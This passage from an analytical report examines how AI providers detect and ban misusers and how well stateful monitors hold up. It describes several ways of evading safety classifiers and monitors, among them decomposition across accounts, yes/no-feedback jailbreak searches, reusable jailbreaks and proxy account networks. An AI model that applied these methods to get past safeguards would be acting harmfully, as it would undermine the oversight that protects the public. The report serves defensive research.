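Another option is to make accounts more expensive, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* recommends stronger identity or payment checks for this reason. But a higher price per phone number may affect honest users more than attackers, who can register several accounts with one number. Using Google account prices from 2013 and 2014, *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) estimated that assuming a separate number for every account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. In one of its examples, a limit of three accounts per number raised the cost of 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, while a person with one account paid the same as before. But people with good reasons to keep several accounts on one number would bear some of the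 cost.

Sun and colleagues also mention rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials. *STAR* (2026) combines the two in a system meant to cap each user's requests without letting the service link them. A cap could slow an attacker who needs thousands of trials to learn what gets through. It would do little against the attack itself, which averaged fewer than six requests per task, no more than many honest users send in an hour.

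## What model providers do with flagged accounts

The proof about unlinkable accounts assumes that a service can see only its traffic. A real provider can also see how an account's owner paid and where they connected from, and it can ask them for a passport. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they use such information, but they leave out most of the numbers an outsider would need to judge how well this works.

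### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's most specific rules apply to developers who build products on its models. According to *Safety checks*, its guide for these developers, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. The guide doesn't define a high risk level or specify how many times counts as "repeatedly".

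This rule could cut off a whole company because of one customer's misuse. OpenAI therefore lets developers attach an identifier to each end user, such as a scrambled email address. It can then delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs extra checks, or block the identifier if it is confident of a violation. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. It also makes developers responsible for stopping blocked users from opening new accounts with them.

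Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a similar count, in which warnings to developers depend on thresholds of violations across the whole account. Again, the page doesn't give values for the thresholds. Anthropic may ban accounts for reasons including repeated violations and account creation from an unsupported location. OpenAI also considers how serious a violation is, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page (2026).

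The most detailed account of enforcement concerns biological weapons. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's July 2025 safety report on a system that can browse the web and use other tools, describes automated scans of conversations followed by human review with biothreat experts. OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police.

Human review matters because many automatic flags are wrong. On a deliberately difficult test set, the model that judged biology conversations caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct. If OpenAI had closed an account for every flag in that test, about a third of the closures would have been mistakes.

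OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from red teamers, people it had asked to attack the system. Every active red teamer entered the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff reviewed and banned them all. This is good evidence that the process catches persistent attackers, but the test used only red-team traffic, so it didn't measure how often the process bans accounts wrongly.

A ban can be useful even if it isn't immediate. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent probing to cause severe harm. It also rated the risk from users who combine harmless answers from several sessions as low, because novices gained little from the system in a test. But the test consisted of one-hour quizzes and was designed to detect only a large effect, so it provides little evidence about a patient attacker who uses a second model to split up the task.

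When a message is flagged for threats of violence, reviewers read it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for closer investigation. OpenAI also uses a user's history for milder measures. It tested GPT-6 Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, on cases where no single message reveals what the user intends.

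### Finding accounts that belong together

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. It doesn't explain how it recognises these accounts. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it doesn't offer in China.

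| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

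None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, OpenAI reported a similar problem, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Most of the evidence in the table comes from outside the text of the requests, and Anthropic used it to connect accounts whose operators had tried to make them look separate. The campaigns were also very large, averaging about 670 exchanges per account, with variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. A decomposition attack of five or six requests, each from a different account, would leave far fewer traces.

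Linking the accounts didn't end the problem either, because the companies bought access through proxy services, which resell it from large pools of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running but doesn't say how many exchanges had already taken place, so the exchange totals show how much the campaigns obtained but little about how quickly Anthropic can detect one.

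Some links are visible only to other companies. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people running such operations may use different AI models at different stages, so each provider may have only part of the history.

### What counting flags can stop

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety classifiers using only yes/no answers. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries and raised many flags. The accounts used were exempt from bans, at least in the OpenAI test.

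A defender who counts flags should notice an attack of that size. Suppose an attacker needs 500,000 queries, the classifier flags one in ten, and the service closes each account at its tenth flag. The attacker would need 5,000 accounts, or 25,000 if the classifier flagged half of the queries. The cost formula adds a penalty for each flagged query, and an exemption from bans sets that penalty to zero. The OpenAI result therefore shows that the classifier could be beaten, but it doesn't show that an ordinary customer, whose accounts can be banned, could have beaten it.

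Most individuals could not manage five thousand accounts, but the proxy network that Anthropic found had four times as many. Such a network could hide the attack from a service that counts each account's flags separately.

Most flags occur while an attacker is still searching for an input that works, so the provider has to act before that search ends. Counting flags does little at any stage against decomposition, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

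Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their ban thresholds, which makes it harder for attackers to stop just short of them. The price and supply of new accounts are also unclear. Anthropic's report on the proxy networks gives no prices, and the University of Cambridge's figures cover only verification by text message.

### Identity checks

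Providers can make accounts harder to replace by checking who owns them. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to prove their identity when they want certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. It doesn't specify which capabilities or what triggers a check. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

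After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited these most often. Honest students and researchers now face the same stricter checks.

OpenAI uses vetting to decide who gets its riskiest capabilities. For ChatGPT agent, it planned a programme that would review life scientists' intended use and their safety and security controls, then give those it approved more detailed answers. It also planned to restrict GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, offering them first to testers and then through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With vetting, a provider no longer has to infer someone's purpose from their requests, but it has to trust the people it approves and protect their accounts from theft.

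Identity checks also create sensitive records. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train models. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users still worried the company might store their data or use it for other purposes.

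### How long the records last

A monitor can connect today's request with one from last month only if the provider has kept the earlier one. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for most business customers who previously had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule as of November, including Claude Fable 5.2.

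| What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|
| Business customers' prompts and answers on these models | 30 days by default |
| Conversations flagged as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores of flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

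A 30-day window is long enough to catch rapid repetition, but a slow decomposition attack could outlast it. If an attacker sends four harmless-looking requests two weeks apart, the attack takes 42 days, and no 30-day window contains more than three of the requests. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations much longer, but the attacker designs these requests to avoid being flagged.

### Customers who refuse logging

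Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to test the model on its verified benchmark because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. Logging can therefore hinder independent evaluation as well as business use.

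Stored conversations can also leak, or a court can demand them. According to the same article, the court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their conversations.

Both companies have since proposed ways to monitor history without holding it themselves. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system Anthropic is developing that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention, although Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and enforces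 its rules.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays with the customer, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who can share the underlying conversations in an appeal.

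The two designs differ in who responds to a flag. Sending flags to the customer works well if someone has stolen an employee's password, but it is little help if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can act in that case, though on much less evidence than a reviewer who reads the conversation would have. Keeping each customer's records in a separate store may also make it harder to connect accounts held by different customers. According to The Batch's article, neither company had published an independent audit or explained exactly how its software would read data that its staff can't see.

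### Wrongful bans

The number of successful appeals is the closest thing to public evidence on wrongful bans. The table compares Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 10.6% |
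| Share of all bans overturned | 0.14% | 0.37% |

The success rate of appeals more than doubled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. The ban figures for the two periods may also cover different things, because the later report explicitly includes bans for using Claude from unsupported regions. That can't explain the most recent jump, though. Anthropic already described its bans this way when it reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the number rose almost eightfold in the following six months.

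The true number of wrongful bans in early 2026 is probably higher than 42,000, because some honest users don't appeal. It is probably much lower than the roughly 1.2 million there would have been if all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest user who has lost their only one. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by type of violation, so it is unclear how many biologists or security specialists lost access for doing their jobs.

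Safety researchers are especially likely to be banned, because testing a safeguard involves sending the same requests as attacking it. OpenAI's staff banned every active red teamer in the two-day test, and the UK institute's work on OpenAI's classifier relied on exempt accounts. An independent researcher without such an arrangement could lose an account partway through a study. OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT agent offered one approved way to do this testing, but only to people selected by invitation or application.

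## Which results carry over from image classifiers to conversations

Results from image classifiers hold for conversational AI only if the conditions behind them hold there too. The table compares the main ones.

| Result for image classifiers | Condition it depends on | Does the condition hold in conversation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer feedback lowers the number of queries | The service returns more than a decision | Yes, it returns text and sometimes logits or reasoning | Carries over |
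| A yes/no answer is enough, given enough queries | The attacker can keep querying a defense that stays the same | Yes for safety classifiers, until the provider bans the attacker | Carries over |
| Rejections teach the attacker | The attacker can see them and try again | Usually, and a refusal may reveal more than a rejection | Carries over |
| A perturbation bound forces near-copies | The attack must stay close to one original | No, a paraphrase keeps its purpose | Does not |
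| Flagged queries cost more than others | The attack triggers flags, and the operator punishes them | Yes for jailbreak searches, rarely for decomposition | Partly |
| A shared store defeats Sybil accounts | An attack's queries resemble each other more than they resemble honest ones | Only for repetitive attacks | Partly |
| Stricter thresholds hurt ordinary users | Harmless and hostile queries overlap | Yes, sometimes completely | Carries over |

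### What an attacker learns from each answer

Access to scores cut the number of queries attackers needed about eightfold in image attacks, and access to logits cut it about tenfold in Kaneko and Baldwin's language model tests. A provider can hide logits and reasoning but must still return the answer, since that is what customers pay for.

The best evidence on whether attacks that see only yes/no answers carry over comes from deployed safety classifiers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the attack on GPT-5's input classifier took 800,000 queries and cost $210. Both attacks used a human-found jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, so the yes/no search defeated only the classifier. The method assumes the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Random answers would probably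 slow the search, although *PopSkipJump* adapted an image attack to handle them.

These query counts are similar to the 1.2 million that the original Boundary Attack needed in 2017. By 2024, image attackers needed only a few hundred, partly because they accepted larger changes to the picture. A hundredfold improvement would reduce the attack on Anthropic's classifiers to 6,600 queries and make it much harder to detect by counting flags. Text attacks may improve more slowly, though. An image attacker can measure progress by the distance to the original picture, while a jailbreaker has no such measure and needs many queries to learn whether a change helped.

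OARS used rejections to find an image detector's similarity threshold. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker that learned similarly from allow/block answers. With one attempt per function, it came within one percentage point of the best available strategy in 92.5% of the simulated settings.

Retries also helped attackers against an actual monitor. When each function had only one matched harmless request, attack success against the monitor with a running summary rose from 39.8% with one attempt to 84.2% with five on new families of tasks.

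*TwinGate* is the main counterexample, because it uses blocked requests to recognise later attempts. In the paper's own tests, attackers who surrounded each harmful piece with harmless text never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

A refusal in conversation can give an attacker more information than a rejected image does, but it also stays in the conversation history. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) points out that each reply depends on that whole history. An attacker who keeps trying in one conversation may therefore face a model that is more likely to refuse, whereas an ordinary image classifier handles each query independently. Starting a new conversation removes that obstacle unless the provider also tracks the account.

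### Why text has no perturbation bound

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers could bound how much an attack changes an image but could not set a similar bound for jailbreaks. An image attack has to preserve the original, because replacing a cat with a dog doesn't count as fooling a classifier. Jailbreaks have no such requirement, because a harmful answer counts as a failure whatever the prompt looked like.

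Even in attacks on image classifiers, the limit on how much an attacker could alter the image applied only to the final version, which is how DazzlePatch evaded AdvQDet. In a conversation, the attacker can change everything except the purpose of the request.

The other half of the near-copy assumption, that honest users rarely send near-copies, fails too, because many people ask a chatbot the same question.

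TwinGate's designers tried to replace the lost bound with one on purpose. Pieces of an attack must be useful for the same goal, so their encodings should lie in a limited region. To avoid detection, they must also stay a minimum distance apart, so only a limited number can fit:

n ≤ (2R / arccos τ)ᵈ

Here n is the number of pieces, R is the radius of the region as an angle, τ is the similarity threshold and d is the number of dimensions in which useful requests can vary. If τ is 0.95 and R is 0.5 radians, the limit is about ten pieces with two dimensions and about 96,000 with ten. Attacks in the tests by Sun and colleagues needed about four pieces, so this limit would rarely stop an attack.

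The designers also argue that each earlier piece rules out a share γ of the possible wordings for the next. Finding piece i then takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ)ⁱ⁻¹ tries. If γ is one half, the fifth piece takes about 16 tries. The number of tries grows exponentially, but a typical attack is complete before the number is large enough to be a serious obstacle.

### A direct test on text

One experiment took Blacklight, a detector built for image attacks, and the attack that defeated it, and applied both to text. The Blacklight paper had reported that the detector caught every attack by TextFooler, which makes a classifier misjudge a film review by replacing words with synonyms. TextFooler first removes one word at a time to see which words matter most, then tries synonyms for those. Its queries are therefore near-copies of the original review, much like the queries of an image attack. For text,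 Blacklight hashes an encoding of the review instead of pixels.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* checked this result. On 100 samples, Blacklight reduced TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%. The paper then applied OARS to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The adapted attack used Blacklight's rejections to find a distance that avoided collisions, then added or removed words and spaces until its queries were that far apart. Its success rate was 78%.

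The successful attacks changed 20% of the words on average, or about 40 words in a 200-word review. That may be enough to change what the review means to a reader, and the researchers didn't report checking whether it did. They called the results preliminary.

The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can learn a text detector's threshold from its rejections. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the attacker had to preserve a particular review. A jailbreaker can write prompts that differ much more from earlier ones, so a detector that compares wording should be easier to evade. Such a detector could still catch an automated search that makes small changes to one prompt.

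### Penalties, shared stores and false alarms

Flagged queries matter for conversational AI because OpenAI and Anthropic both ban accounts. If one query in ten were flagged and each account were banned at its tenth flag, the 660,000 queries sent to Anthropic's model would have used up 6,600 accounts. The accounts would have cost about $1,700 at $0.26 each for text-message verification in the US, five times as much as the queries.

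At these prices, a flag costs about 50 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated a far higher ratio for social platforms, 1,000 to 10,000, based on posting limits and ban rules. An AI provider could raise the ratio by also requiring a payment card or passport. Decomposition attacks rarely trigger flags, so they avoid most of this cost.

A shared store like Blacklight's should also work against repetitive attacks on language models, whichever accounts they come from. It is much less effective when the pieces of an attack look like ordinary requests. In 2026, Brown and colleagues tested attacks by AI agents and found that standard monitors did poorly when the evidence was spread over many accounts.

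A monitor blocks some honest users' requests because it has to decide on each request as it arrives. On one set of requests in the tests by Sun and colleagues, a monitor with a perfect map from requests to functions blocked 22.35% of the matched harmless requests, while a method that could see the whole series in advance blocked 17.12%.

False alarms are therefore a bigger problem in conversation than they were for images. Even with a stricter threshold, Blacklight flagged fewer than 1% of harmless images in one large test. Sun and colleagues asked a language model whether small sets of requests together completed a harmful task. To catch every harmful set, the model had to flag 48.3% of the sets that did not complete a harmful task. On new families of tasks, the tested monitors had to block at least 65.4% of matched harmless requests to stop every attack. These rates apply to requests chosen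 to be hard to distinguish from harmful ones, so they would be much lower for ordinary traffic.

### One jailbreak for many requests

RayS and HopSkipJump start again with every new picture. A jailbreak can work on many requests, which spreads the cost of finding it. If the search takes S queries, the attacker uses the result on k requests and each use takes q queries, then

queries per request = S/k + q

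The attack on Anthropic's classifiers produced a reusable jailbreak of this kind. The researchers developed it on one question and it then worked on questions it had not been tuned for. With S at 660,000 and up to 50 queries per use, the formula gives:

| Number of harmful requests | Queries per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 660,050 |
| 100 | 6,650 |
| 1,000 | 710 |
| 10,000 | 116 |

Spread over 1,000 requests, the search costs 33 cents per request. Groups can also share the cost. In a week-long public test of an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. They found only one fully universal jailbreak, but anyone who learned of it could have used it.

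Reuse makes it more important to catch the search, because the finished jailbreak may trigger few flags. But reuse may also give the provider another chance to detect the attack. If attackers put the same jailbreak text into thousands of requests, those requests again contain near-copies, which a shared store could find even across accounts. Rewording the text might hide the repetition, but it might also stop the jailbreak from working. Once the provider blocks the jailbreak, the attackers have to run a new search.

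An attacker can reuse less from a decomposition attack, since each harmful task has to be split into its own pieces. But the attacker can learn from one set of tasks how to present requests and use that knowledge on others, as the simulated attacker did in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

### Deciding what counts as success

An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within the bound, and a program can check both. The answer to a jailbreak may be vague, incomplete or false, so someone has to judge how harmful it is. Rando and colleagues criticise tests that count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. They also note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. When the judge is automated, a defense that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

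The criterion for a successful attack can vary even within one study. Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak as successful when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply. They required a score of at least 0.80 on a standard measure of textual overlap to count hidden instructions as leaked.

The results for Anthropic's classifiers show how much the scoring method matters. The researchers graded answers to unseen biology questions by their technical detail. The attack scored 25.5% on average, excluding empty replies. With extra prompting the average rose to 68%, and the best result within 50 queries per question averaged 80.4%. A provider could describe the same attack as a limited success or as a serious failure of its defenses, depending on which number it chose.

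Attackers face this uncertainty too. Someone who gets a banned picture past a filter can see that it worked, but a novice who receives a biology answer may not know whether it is correct. A service could exploit this by giving suspected attackers false answers, and deceiving the attacker is one of the claimed achievements of the cooperative-agent defense. But an honest user who was wrongly suspected would also receive a false answer, which could do more harm than a refusal. Deception is also harder in programming, where an attacker can run the code to check it.

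### Evidence from defenses without a history

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, most of which succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defenses include special instructions to the model, extra training, filters and hidden tests for manipulation. They are stateless, meaning they judge each request without comparing it with earlier ones.

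The results apply most directly to the parts of a stateful monitor that assess individual requests. For example, an attacker who can lower a prompt's suspicion score could keep the prompt out of the buffer that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks on filters looked harmless, so a filter could catch them only by flagging many more legitimate requests. Keeping a longer history of requests doesn't solve this problem if each request looks ordinary.

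Nasr and colleagues' success rates don't transfer to stateful defenses. They gave attackers ample computing power and showed them the filters' confidence scores, which services usually hide. They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that would be. Stateful defenses work mainly by making attacks harder, because attackers are flagged and banned and then need new accounts. Eykholt and colleagues object to tests that leave these measures out. They found that all 31 defenses against adversarial examples in an IBM software toolbox either filtered inputs or tried to make the model more robust.

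The retests add to the evidence that designers overestimate their own defenses. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses, and for Blacklight and AdvQDet. Outside researchers have tested stateful monitors for language models much less.

Nasr and colleagues also found that people are still better than programs at attacking language models, although programs are better at finding adversarial images. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 human participants together succeeded in all of them. A skilled person who finds a jailbreak in a few varied attempts leaves no long series of similar queries, so a monitor designed to detect automated searches could easily miss the attack.
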